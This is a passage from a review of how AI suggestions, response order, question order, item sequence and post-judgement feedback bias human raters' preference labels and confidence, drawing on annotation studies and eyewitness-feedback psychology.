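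The students rejected about three in ten suggestions, and that share stayed steady over the two rounds. Many of their corrections fixed obvious mistakes, such as the model treating a tweet about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip as a comment on government policy. But experts had not labelled the new tweets, so nobody knows how many subtler mistakes the students missed.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger test, with suggestions from language models. In it, 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment covered 200 excerpts about the pandemic, with 20 possible tags and five workers per excerpt. When the workers saw no suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87% of them, depending on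 the display. Telling workers that the tags came from an AI did little to reduce this effect. Highlighting the suggested tags in advance increased unanimity the most, with all five workers applying 38% of GPT-4's tags, up from 8%.

In the main experiment, workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers and reported understanding the task better, although they didn't work any faster. Their results on built-in comprehension checks did not change significantly. The checks used only easy items, and the study had no expert labels for the rest, so we can't tell from it whether the tags became more accurate. If they didn't, a developer who gave extra weight to confident workers could be giving extra weight to GPT-4's suggestions without improving accuracy.

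The assisted labels also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure that falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The content of the dataset changed too: unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

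### Agreement without accuracy

A shared hint can increase agreement while making labels less accurate. Suppose two raters each choose correctly 70% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. Now suppose both see the same hint, which is right only half the time, and each follows it on half of the pairs, chosen at random. Each rater's accuracy falls to 60%, but agreement rises to about 65%. If the hint is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 80% and agreement to about 73%. Agreement rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the hint helped.

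Developers often use agreement between raters to decide which preference labels to keep. Filtering out pairs on which raters disagree would still keep the pairs on which everyone followed the same bad hint. A hint that always favours one kind of response, such as the longer one, would also introduce a systematic error into the labels.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, planted errors in suggestions to see which errors people would catch. They asked 2,784 raters to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. Raters caught 82% of altered digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be caught only by understanding the reporting rules.

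Deference doesn't fully explain that last result. One correct suggestion also required technical knowledge to verify, and only 21% of raters accepted it. The raters apparently found these rules hard to apply, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. Every rater saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

The experiment also tested whether trust depends on a hint's record by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how raters handled the next seven. Raters may not have recognised the early mistakes, or their existing views may have mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Raters also rejected fewer suggestions when doing so required the extra effort of typing in the correct figure.

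*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison with unassisted raters. In this Google DeepMind study, people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. One group worked without AI help, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them, a lower rate than people achieved on their own.

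Raters did best when shown search results and quoted evidence without the fact-checker's verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this material raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters, a difference that was not significant. The evidence may have been useful even when the fact-checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

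Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that raters might always defer to an AI that "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. The raters here still rejected some correct verdicts, but they deferred to wrong ones often enough to cancel the benefit.

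The overall effect of such a display depends on how often the verdict is right. The verdict was right on 60.5% of sentences, and a gain of about 15 points on those adds roughly 9 points to overall accuracy. A loss of about 22 points on the remaining sentences would cancel that gain. If the verdict were right 90% of the time, with the same gain and loss, the display would add about 11 points.

The effect of hints also depends on the raters' skill, because more skilled raters gain less from a correct verdict and lose more from a wrong one. In a later round by Jain and colleagues with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice. Showing evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence now reduced accuracy overall.

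Developers can avoid influencing raters' first judgement by collecting it before showing any hint. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled speakers' attributes in several languages, revealed the model's answers only after raters had given their own. Information shown after a judgement can still change how confident people feel about it.

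## How order changes the choice

Order can affect labels through the position of the responses, the sequence of questions about one item and the sequence of items in a session. A developer can hide model names, scores and suggestions, but one response still has to come first. Researchers have tested the effect of response position on ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. The evidence on question and item order comes mostly from people sorting tweets or judging the size of circles, so it applies less directly to preference labels.

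### The position of the two responses

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater chooses response A depends only on d, A's score minus B's. A position effect adds a second term, g, for the advantage of being shown first:

P(A chosen when shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + g)))

P(A chosen when shown second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − g)))

If g is 0, position makes no difference. If g is negative, raters favour the second response.

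Suppose A is better by 0.5, so raters unaffected by position would choose it 62% of the time. With a bias toward the first response of g = 0.4, raters choose A 71% of the time when it comes first and 52.5% when it comes second. If the software always puts A first, say because it comes from the newer model, 71% of the labels favor A, and a reward model trained on them learns a gap of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error. If the order is random, A comes first in half of the comparisons and is chosen 61.8% of the time overall, close to the 62% expected without position bias.

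Randomizing the order works less well when the order effect is large. With g = 1.5, raters choose A 88% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is about 57.5%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.3. Raters still choose A more often overall, but the developer needs nearly three times as many labels to be equally sure of that, and the reward model learns that the two responses are closer in quality than they are.

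The same g changes the choice more when the responses are close in quality. With g = 0.4, moving a response that is better by 0.5 from second place to first raises its share of choices by nearly 19 percentage points. For a response that is better by 3, the share rises by less than 4 points, from 93% to 97%. Testing raters on pairs that differ widely in quality can therefore reveal almost no position effect, even if the same raters would show a clear one on close pairs.

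#### Tests with human raters

For *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare chatbot answers on a smartphone. The raters chose one answer or a tie and recorded a spoken reason. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same on more than 90% of them on average. Verdicts also split about evenly between the two positions. Every model appeared equally often in each position, so a strong position effect would have made the split uneven.

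Two features of the study probably raised the consistency figure. First, three people judged each pair and the researchers took the majority verdict, which is more consistent than one person's. If each rater gave their usual verdict 87% of the time and there were no ties, one rater's two verdicts would match on about 77% of repeated pairs, while the majority verdicts of three such raters would match on about 91%. Second, the researchers compared every model with every other, from GPT-4o, which was among the best in most languages, to small models that consistently ranked at the bottom. In many pairs, one response must have been clearly better, so position was unlikely to change the verdict.

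Koo and colleagues tested the effect of position alongside that of majority claims. Crowd workers again judged each pair of answers twice, this time once in each order, and were told to open System A's answer before System B's. Koo and colleagues reported how often workers chose the same position both times, counting only the more popular position. This happened on 20% of pairs, compared with about 25% for someone choosing at random.

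There can be a position effect even when the result is below the chance level. If workers chose one position twice on 20% of pairs and the other position twice on another 20%, they were unsteady but had no overall lean. If they never chose the other position twice, they chose the favoured one 60% of the time. The published figure doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, but it implies that workers chose the same answer in both orders on 60% to 80% of pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% stability, which is within that range. Ordinary unsteadiness could therefore explain most of the changes, so an audit has to separate it from a position effect.

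The two studies suggest that position has a modest effect on people, smaller than the effect Koo and colleagues found in many AI judges. If so, random order would correct most of it. But both studies used fairly short answers, with a limit of 300 words in *PARIKSHA*. Raters now also compare long reports and the work of AI agents, and may half forget the first output by the time they finish the second. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews earlier psychology research describing a tendency to remember the first and last items in a sequence best and to judge well-remembered items more favourably. When there are only two outputs, one is first and the other is last, so it is hard to predict which would benefit.

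### The order of the questions

Survey researchers have long known that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) cite two examples in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. Swapping two questions about abortion changed the opinions people reported, and reordering the questions on an anxiety scale raised the scores.

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had tested the order of questions about tweets. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) examined how the structure of the task changes what people label as hate speech. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of conference slides on the project, describes the question layouts. The researchers recruited 1,007 people to label 20 tweets. One layout asked whether each tweet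 was best described as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The others split the choice into two yes-or-no questions and showed the second only after a particular answer to the first.

Kern and colleagues later summarised the results. The last column below adds the two published percentages together.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three categories | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
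| Hate speech first, then offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

The table shows that asking about offensive language first made both the offensive label and the hate speech label rarer. Kern and colleagues instead describe this result as the converse of the hate-first result, which would mean that the offensive label became more common. The layout helps to explain why both labels became rarer, because a rater who answered "no" to the first question in the offensive-first layout never saw the question about hate speech, and the tweet received neither label. The figures for offensive language probably count only tweets that raters did not also label as hate speech, since the three-category question allowed just one answer.

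In both two-step layouts, raters more often gave the answer that spared them a second question. In the hate-first layout, a "yes" to hate speech ended the task for that tweet, and the hate speech label became more common. In the offensive-first layout, a "no" to offensive language ended it, and the share of tweets with neither label rose from about 19% to 27%. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents sometimes give incorrect answers to shorten a questionnaire, and some raters here may have done the same. Others may have seen "hateful" and "offensive" as separate categories and answered "no" when asked whether a hateful tweet was offensive.

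#### When raters answer both questions

The five-layout experiment by Kern and colleagues removed this shortcut by having raters answer both questions regardless of their first answer. When the two questions about a tweet came one after the other on separate screens, order made little difference. Raters marked 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. For offensive language, the two orders differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The tweets and raters differed from those in the 2022 experiment, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that skipping the second question mattered more than order. *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's 2025 dissertation, identifies the difference between one screen and two as one of the main findings of the 2022 experiment.

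Order mattered more when raters answered one question for all 50 tweets and then the other question for the same tweets. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired raters may have done the second pass less carefully. Raters had also already read every tweet once, and a remark may seem less shocking the second time.

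The 4.6-point difference for offensive language is solid, but the 1.4-point difference for hate speech on consecutive screens is less certain. Kern and colleagues report that the smaller difference is 5.93 times its standard error, which would make it highly significant. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the published percentages. It would be only about 2.1 even if all 18,000 or so labels were independent, and differences between raters lower it further. Those differences explained 3% of the variation in labels in the 2022 experiment, and a similar share here would reduce the ratio to about 1.3, below the usual threshold for significance. The same calculation gives about 4 for the 4.6-point difference. The true ratios are probably somewhat higher because all groups judged the same tweets, but not by enough to explain the reported 5.93.

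#### Possible effects on preference labels

Preference tasks often include several questions about each pair, such as the five scores in the NVIDIA project. If raters score correctness last, errors may be fresh in their minds when they compare the responses. If they score clarity last, they may give style more weight. The experiments with tweets make this plausible, but they don't show how large the effect would be or whether it would change many choices.

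A more obvious risk is that raters will choose answers that let them avoid follow-up questions. If a form asks for a written explanation only when the rater chooses "much better", some raters will choose "slightly better" to avoid the writing, and the strength ratings will understate the differences between responses. If the form first asks whether either response is unsafe, and shows the comparison only after a "no", a rater in a hurry can finish sooner by calling one unsafe. The raters in *Bias in the Loop* similarly avoided typing in corrections. Asking for the same amount of work after every answer removes the incentive.

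### The order of the items

The 2022 experiment also tested whether earlier tweets affect the labels on later ones. Raters judged a group of moderately hateful tweets after either milder or more hateful ones. Eckman and colleagues report that raters labelled 51% of the moderate tweets as hate speech after the milder ones, but only 33% after the more hateful ones. This is a contrast effect, in which an item seems less extreme after a more extreme one. The opposite is assimilation, in which an item seems more like the ones before it. Beck and colleagues give the example of one unethical politician making other politicians seem less ethical.

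Raters sometimes notice that they judge a text by contrast with the ones before it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people rated how subjective texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of them rated 250 of the texts again about four months later. One said afterwards that several subjective texts in a row may have prompted a search for signs of objectivity, and so higher objectivity ratings for the next texts. The study didn't test this rater's impression. It cites earlier reports of sequence effects in other tasks, including 2017 work by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn on ratings of emotional intensity.

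#### Circles of different sizes

Tweets have no agreed correct label, so it is hard to tell which order produces more accurate answers. Wang and Pananjady avoided this problem by asking crowd workers to rank circles by size. The workers saw the circles one at a time and judged where each fell within the whole set, from the bottom 10% to the top 10%. They knew how many circles there would be and earned a bonus for accuracy, but could not change earlier answers.

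In the first experiment, 240 workers saw the same five circles, and the researchers used all 120 possible orders. Scores for different circles were closest together at the start of the sequence and spread out later, so the smallest circles scored higher when they came early and the largest scored higher when they came late. This is sensible, since someone who has seen only one circle doesn't know whether larger or smaller ones will follow.

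Wang and Pananjady use a formula to describe how a rater scores circles by size when seeing them one at a time. If a new circle is the r-th smallest of the t circles seen so far, it scores r / (t + 1). The first circle always scores 1/2, whatever its size. The second scores 2/3 if it is larger than the first and 1/3 if it is smaller. They prove that, when every order is equally likely, these scores are the best possible guesses at the final ranking, as measured by squared error. A rater can therefore make the best possible guess at every step and still produce scores that depend on order.

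Such scores can also put two items in the wrong order. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and the second smallest last. The formula gives the first circle 1/2 and the last 2/6, although the last is larger, and 40 of the workers gave scores that ranked those two circles wrongly. Poor memory explains only part of this, because 16 of the 25 workers who correctly remembered that the last circle was larger had still ranked the two wrongly. Another 50 workers saw the sequence with those two circles swapped, and 49 ranked them correctly.

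In another experiment, 50 workers judged ten circles each on a scale from 1 to 10. One group saw five small circles and then five large ones. The other saw the five large circles twice, in different random orders. The last five circles were identical for both groups, but averaged 8.99 in the first and 6.78 in the second. Much of this difference was correct, because the workers had to rank each circle within their own set, and a large circle is less exceptional among other large ones. The shift within the second group is better evidence of a sequence effect, because its average rating for the same circles in the same set fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second.

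#### A gradual decline

Beck and colleagues reanalysed the labels from the five-layout experiment to look for slower changes. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. The tweets were in random order, so the later ones should have been no milder on average.

The evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks. All 15 raters who judged a batch saw it in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position. If milder tweets fell late in several batches by chance, every rater's labels would show the same false decline. The published standard errors are about right for 44,550 independent labels, but those labels cover only 3,000 tweets. If labels on the same tweet correlate at 0.3, for example, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large, and the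 decline would still be significant for offensive language but not for hate speech. Beck and colleagues themselves mention faulty randomisation as a possible explanation.

The results for the separate layouts don't clarify matters. Five of the ten possible declines (two labels in each of five layouts) were significant. The significant declines for hate speech were in the two layouts that asked about offensive language first, and those for offensive language were in the three layouts in which raters finished with each tweet before moving on.

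### Rival explanations

Several causes can make labels depend on the order of items, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | What the rater does | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Compares the item with recent ones | The label depends on the items just before it |
| Fatigue | Reads less carefully as the session goes on | Accuracy and stability fall, then recover after a break |
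| Shortcuts | Gives whichever answer takes least effort | One answer becomes more common, and which one depends on the layout |
| Learning the task | Gets better at spotting what matters | Accuracy rises and stays higher after a break |
| Learning the range | Finds out how good or bad the items get | Early scores cluster in the middle and later ones spread out |

The 18-point difference in the 2022 experiment fits contrast well, but learning the range of tweets could also produce it, because raters who had seen only mild tweets had no reason to expect worse. Contrast with the last few items should fade once a rater has seen a more typical mix, while knowledge of the range should remain.

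Beck and colleagues tentatively favour fatigue or boredom as the cause of the gradual decline, since raters had the same number of judgements to make in every layout. But if tired raters sometimes answered at random, the hate speech label would become more common rather than rarer, moving from about 30% of tweets towards 50%. The decline makes more sense if tired raters fell back on "no" as the easy answer. They may also have become used to unpleasant tweets and raised their standard for what counts as hateful. Without correct labels to compare against, the data can't show whether the later judgements were worse or better.

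Learning can outweigh fatigue, at least over longer periods. The unassisted raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study became more accurate between rounds, probably because of practice. The early labels from a new group of raters may therefore be the least accurate, even though the raters are not yet tired.

Wang and Pananjady's review also covers studies of court decisions and loan reviews, which found that people were less likely to make the same decision twice in a row. They may have expected good and bad cases to alternate more often than chance would produce, a form of the gambler's fallacy. Similarly, a rater who has just chosen the left-hand response four times may begin to feel that the right-hand one is due. This effect is easy to mistake for contrast, but it depends on the rater's own earlier answers rather than the quality of the earlier items.

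#### How item order could reach a preference label

Asking raters to choose between two responses, instead of scoring each one separately, should reduce some sequence effects. If a run of terrible answers makes a rater more generous, both responses in the next pair benefit and the gap between them stays the same, so the choice shouldn't change. The ranking errors in the circle experiment are also less likely, because a rater can usually see both responses at once and doesn't have to compare one with a memory of the other.

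But earlier items can still change which quality the rater cares about. Someone who has just caught three invented citations may check facts more carefully on the next pair and choose a plain, accurate answer over a polished one. After three wordy answers, the same person might choose the shorter response. Strength ratings can also shift, because "much better" means something different to a rater who has seen only close pairs than to one who has seen several lopsided ones. Fatigue and shortcuts can affect any choice, and if a tired rater started choosing the first response by default, the position effect would grow during the session. These predictions are based on other kinds of task, and the experiments with tweets and circles did not test them.

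The mix of items can matter as well as their order. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, asked two people to mark uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. Most of the second batch came from 2026 papers. The raters almost never found uses from 2019 annoying, but the researchers kept some in the batch because the share of a category can change how readily people apply it. A developer who sends raters only the hardest pairs could change the raters' standards in the same way.

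Beck and colleagues recommend random order until researchers understand the causes better. They note that developers often order items to suit the model's training, for example by using software to select the items from which the model would learn most. Randomising once for the whole project isn't enough, because five raters who share a shuffled list can all judge a given pair just after the same run of bad responses. Any resulting error survives averaging and looks like agreement. If each rater gets a separately shuffled list, the influence of earlier items varies from person to person and mostly averages out. Fatigue will still make some judgements worse, but it will affect all kinds of pairs about equally, instead of mainly those the software left until last.

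## How feedback changes confidence in a judgement already made

Feedback that arrives after a rater submits a preference label can change the confidence the rater later reports, though it can't change the label unless the software allows edits. Suppose a rater chooses response A and would have reported 60% confidence, but first sees a message saying that most other raters also chose A. When asked how sure they were, the rater may now say 80%. The label's accuracy hasn't changed, so the confidence rating has become a less reliable guide to it.

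Feedback that raises confidence more for wrong labels than for right ones is a problem for anyone who wants to use confidence to separate good labels from bad, for example by giving hesitant labels less weight in training. If feedback added 15 points to every confidence rating, calibration would change, but the labels with the highest confidence would still be the most likely to be right, and a developer could subtract the 15 points. If it adds more to wrong labels, higher confidence is no longer a reliable sign that a label is right, and subtracting the same amount from every rating can't correct this.

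Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from eyewitness psychology. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s because juries tend to believe confident witnesses and police officers often comment on a witness's choice.

### "Good, you identified the suspect"

Wells and Bradfield reported the best-known experiment in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998). *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) recounts that 352 people watched security footage of a gunman entering a shop. The experimenter then asked them to pick out the gunman from photographs of five other men, so every choice was wrong.

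The experimenter then told some witnesses, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect". Others heard that the suspect was a different man in the lineup, and a control group heard nothing. A short time later, everyone answered the same questions, including how certain they had been when they made their choice, how well they had seen the gunman, how much attention they had paid to his face and how willing they would be to testify.

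Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have been about equally certain before the experimenter spoke. Most of the questions were also about what had happened before then. A comment made after the video can't change how well anyone saw the gunman, so any difference between the groups in how well they said they saw him is a distortion.

Greenspan (2018), in *A New Method of Studying Confidence Malleability*, reports an effect of confirming feedback on remembered certainty of d = 1.56. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 1.56 means the average witness who heard "Good" reported more certainty than about 94% of the control group. Confirming feedback raised the answers to ten of the eleven questions.

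Telling witnesses that they were wrong had much less effect. It changed the answers to four questions, with a d of 0.27. Later accounts disagree about whether certainty was one of the four. Greenspan writes that it was not, but Wells, Olson and Charman (2003) write in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* that this feedback did lower remembered certainty.

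### The size of the effect across studies

*Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined the results of 20 experimental tests, with more than 2,400 participants in total. It found that confirming feedback had large effects on most measures, including witnesses' reports of their certainty, view and attention. The effects were smaller for more objective questions, such as how long the culprit had been in view, and for feedback that the witness was wrong.

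Steblay, Wells and Douglass repeated the analysis in 2014 with about 7,000 participants. The slide presentation *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* lists their main results for confirming feedback. The last column below gives each result as a percentage, again assuming a bell curve.

| What witnesses reported | Effect size (d) | Share of the control group that the average witness with feedback exceeded |
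|---|---|---|
| Certainty when choosing | 0.98 | 84% |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 | 84% |
| Having a good basis for the choice | 0.90 | 82% |
| Ease of choosing | 0.86 | 81% |
| Quality of view | 0.58 | 72% |
| Attention paid | 0.48 | 68% |

The pooled effect on certainty is well below the 1.56 of the original experiment, but still large by the usual standards of psychology. It is most visible at the top of the confidence scale. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports that in the 2014 analysis, 29% of mistaken witnesses who had received feedback reported at least 80% confidence, compared with 6% of those who had not.

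Bradfield now publishes as Douglass, so the discoverers of the effect also helped to write the meta-analyses. Other research groups have found it too, including with children, older people and witnesses who said that the culprit was not in the lineup. For *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (2007), Wright and Skagerberg questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes at a British identification suite, both before and after telling them whether they had picked the suspect or a "filler", a person known to be innocent. This feedback was true and not randomly assigned, so the design is weaker than the laboratory version, but it extends the finding beyond students watching videos. The answers witnesses gave before feedback helped to distinguish those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler, so they contained useful information that later feedback could spoil.

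### Larger effects on people who are wrong

Everyone in the original experiment was wrong, so it couldn't show whether feedback affects mistaken and accurate witnesses equally. Bradfield, Wells and Olson (2002) tested this in *The Damaging Effect of Confirming Feedback on the Relation Between Eyewitness Certainty and Identification Accuracy*. Without feedback, certainty and accuracy correlated at 0.58. With confirming feedback, the correlation fell to 0.37, because feedback raised the certainty of mistaken witnesses most. Based on the squared correlations, certainty could account for about 34% of the variation in accuracy without feedback and 14% with it. *Post-identification Feedback to Eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Smalarz, 2019), a review of 20 years of research, also highlights the especially strong effects on mistaken witnesses.

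Greenspan offers an explanation based on Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes from outside evidence when their internal evidence is weak. A witness who guessed would therefore rely more on the experimenter's opinion than one who remembers the culprit's face clearly. Accurate witnesses also tend to start out more certain, so their certainty has less room to rise.

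Confirming feedback could make raters' confidence a worse guide to which preference labels are right. Suppose that 70 out of 100 labels are right. Without feedback, raters report high confidence on 35 of the right labels and 3 of the wrong ones, so a high-confidence label is right 92% of the time. If confirming feedback raises these numbers to 42 and 12, high-confidence labels are right only 78% of the time, which is not much better than the 70% for all labels.

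People who rely on witnesses' confidence can lose information in the same way. Smalarz describes a 2014 experiment in which she and Wells showed evaluators videotaped testimony and asked them to judge whether each witness was accurate. The evaluators believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both when the witnesses had received confirming feedback. Smalarz's 2015 experiment did not reproduce this loss, so the effect on evaluators' judgement is less certain than the effect on the witnesses themselves.

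### Remembering confidence or inferring it

The leading explanation is that witnesses never formed a clear impression of how certain they were at the time, so when asked later, they infer it from what they now know. A witness who has just heard "Good" may reason that anyone who picked the right man must have been fairly sure. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument about preferences.

If this account is right, people who have received feedback should report similar levels of past and present confidence. Wells and colleagues cite an experiment by Semmler, Brewer and Wells that compared the two. After confirming feedback, witnesses asked how confident they had been at the time averaged 74.4, and those asked how confident they were now averaged 72.5. If the first group had been able to remember their earlier confidence, their average should have been clearly lower.

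#### Thinking about confidence before feedback

If the effect arises from a missing memory, creating that memory before feedback should reduce it. In a 1999 experiment, Wells and Bradfield had some witnesses spend three minutes before feedback thinking privately about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. This largely removed the effect. Greenspan adds that the same exercise gave no protection after feedback. This also fits the account, because witnesses would then be reflecting on an impression that feedback had already shaped.

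In a later study by Quinlivan and colleagues, the protection had disappeared when witnesses reported their confidence a week afterwards. Greenspan suggests that they may have forgotten their private thoughts faster than they forgot the feedback.

People who have put a figure on their confidence may still be unable to recall it later. In Greenspan's own experiments, participants picked someone from a lineup and said how confident they were. At a second session, the researcher reminded them of their answer but changed the number for some of them by 20 points up or down. Nearly all of these participants failed to notice. Those whose number had gone up later remembered being more confident and having had a better view, while those whose number had gone down remembered being less confident and having had a worse view.

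#### A delay of 48 hours

Wells and colleagues tested whether time alone changes the effect. They showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man on a roof dropping an object down an air shaft, then explained that he was planting a bomb. The students were asked to pick him out from six photographs, none of which showed him. Some received feedback immediately and others two days later, when the experimenter showed them the photographs again. The researchers also varied when the students answered the questions. The table gives how certain the students remembered being, on average.

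| Timing | No feedback | Told they were right | Told they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and questions on the first day | 37% | 64% | 49% |
| Feedback on the first day, questions 48 hours later | 44% | 76% | 45% |
| Feedback and questions 48 hours later | 44% (same group as above) | 71% | 37% |

Confirming feedback raised remembered certainty by about 30 points overall, and neither kind of delay made a significant difference. The researchers had expected late feedback to have less effect, because witnesses would have had two days to think about what they had seen. They had also recognised that it might have more effect, because any memory of the original feeling would have faded. They argue that delay had neither effect because there was hardly any memory to strengthen or fade.

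The result fits the inference account but doesn't prove it. Wells and colleagues calculated that they had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of delayed questioning, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The delay also differs from the private reflection exercise because nobody directed the students to think about their confidence during those two days, and most of them may never have done so.

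The distorted answers were also consistent. Students who answered on the first day answered again on the second, and in the confirming group the two confidence ratings correlated at 0.88. A developer who checked confidence ratings by repeating the question would find them steady, even if feedback had inflated them before the first answer.

Asking people whether feedback influenced them doesn't help much either. Of the students told they were right, 65% said the feedback had not affected their confidence rating. Among students who denied any influence, confidence averaged 6.7 out of 10 for those told they were right and 4.1 for those told they were wrong. Among those who admitted it, the averages were 7.6 and 4.7, a gap not significantly different from the first.

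#### Why bad news has less effect

The inference account doesn't by itself explain why confirming feedback has a much larger effect than disconfirming feedback. If people work out their past confidence from what they know now, learning they were wrong should lower it. In the 48-hour experiment, students told they were wrong recalled an average confidence of about 44%, slightly above the 41% average for students given no feedback.

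Greenspan describes a fuller version of the account by Charman and colleagues, the Selective Cue Integration Framework, which divides the process into three stages. A witness first looks for internal evidence, such as a clear memory of the face. If that is weak, the witness looks for outside evidence, mainly to support the choice, and tends to dismiss anything that contradicts it before considering whether the source is credible. Finally, the witness checks whether the supporting evidence comes from a credible source.

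Greenspan's false reminders support this explanation. Reminding people of a lower number than they had given reduced their remembered confidence about as much as a higher number raised it. People can therefore remember having been less confident, and disconfirming feedback probably has a weak effect because they resist hearing that they were wrong. A misquoted number doesn't provoke the same resistance, because it appears to be their own answer.

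The evidence on whether the credibility of the person giving feedback matters is mixed. Quinlivan and colleagues removed the effect of feedback by making witnesses suspect that this person was inaccurate or untruthful. But Erickson, Wetmore and Neuschatz found that confirming feedback from an informant two days later still raised confidence when the informant was a compromised source. Disconfirming feedback also lowered confidence in their study, so the asymmetry between confirming and disconfirming feedback is common but not universal.

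### Agreement messages and approval from reviewers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether raters remember being more confident in a preference label after being told that others agreed with it. We therefore have to judge whether the eyewitness effect applies to raters by comparing preference labelling with eyewitness identification.

Some of the feedback raters receive is very similar to the feedback given to eyewitnesses in experiments. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe an experiment by Luus and Wells (1994) in which pairs of people saw a staged theft and then separately tried to identify the thief from photographs that did not include him. Witnesses who were told that their partner had chosen the same person were significantly more confident than those who were told nothing about their partner's choice. Raters who are told that most others chose the same response get much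 the same information. A reviewer who approves a batch of labels resembles the experimenter who says "Good", since both seem to be in a position to know the answer.

Raters may also remember their own judgements poorly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters of AI outputs do not notice when researchers swap their recorded choices. If people can't always remember which response they chose, they are unlikely to remember whether they were 60% or 80% sure.

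#### When agreement is real evidence

Agreement messages, however, are usually true, and agreement can be good evidence that a label is right. Suppose each rater is right on 70% of pairs, independently of the others, and the screen compares each label with the majority label of five other raters. That majority is right on about 84% of pairs. A rater who matches it is right 92% of the time, and one who doesn't is right only 31% of the time. In this case, a rater who becomes more confident after an agreement message is reasoning well, and the new confidence rating may be better calibrated than the old one.

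Raters asked "How sure are you now?" can reasonably take the message into account, but "How sure were you when you chose?" is about their certainty before they saw it. If raters give the same answer to both, as the witnesses did, the rating mixes the rater's own certainty with the opinions of the group. The developer already has the other raters' labels, so using this rating as additional evidence counts those opinions twice.

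Agreement messages also mislead in the cases where an independent confidence rating would be most useful. Suppose a response contains an error polished enough to fool most people, so that each rater is right only 20% of the time. About 98% of the raters who are told that others agree with them will be wrong. The message makes them more confident in the shared mistake, and a rater who noticed the error receives no support.

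#### Material that raters can reread

A rater can often reread both responses, whereas an eyewitness can't watch the crime again. A rater who rereads them has fresh evidence and should depend less on feedback. This is probably the best reason to expect feedback to affect raters' confidence less than witnesses', at least when the responses differ in a way that can be checked, such as when one contains a program that fails to run. But raters in a hurry may not reread the responses.

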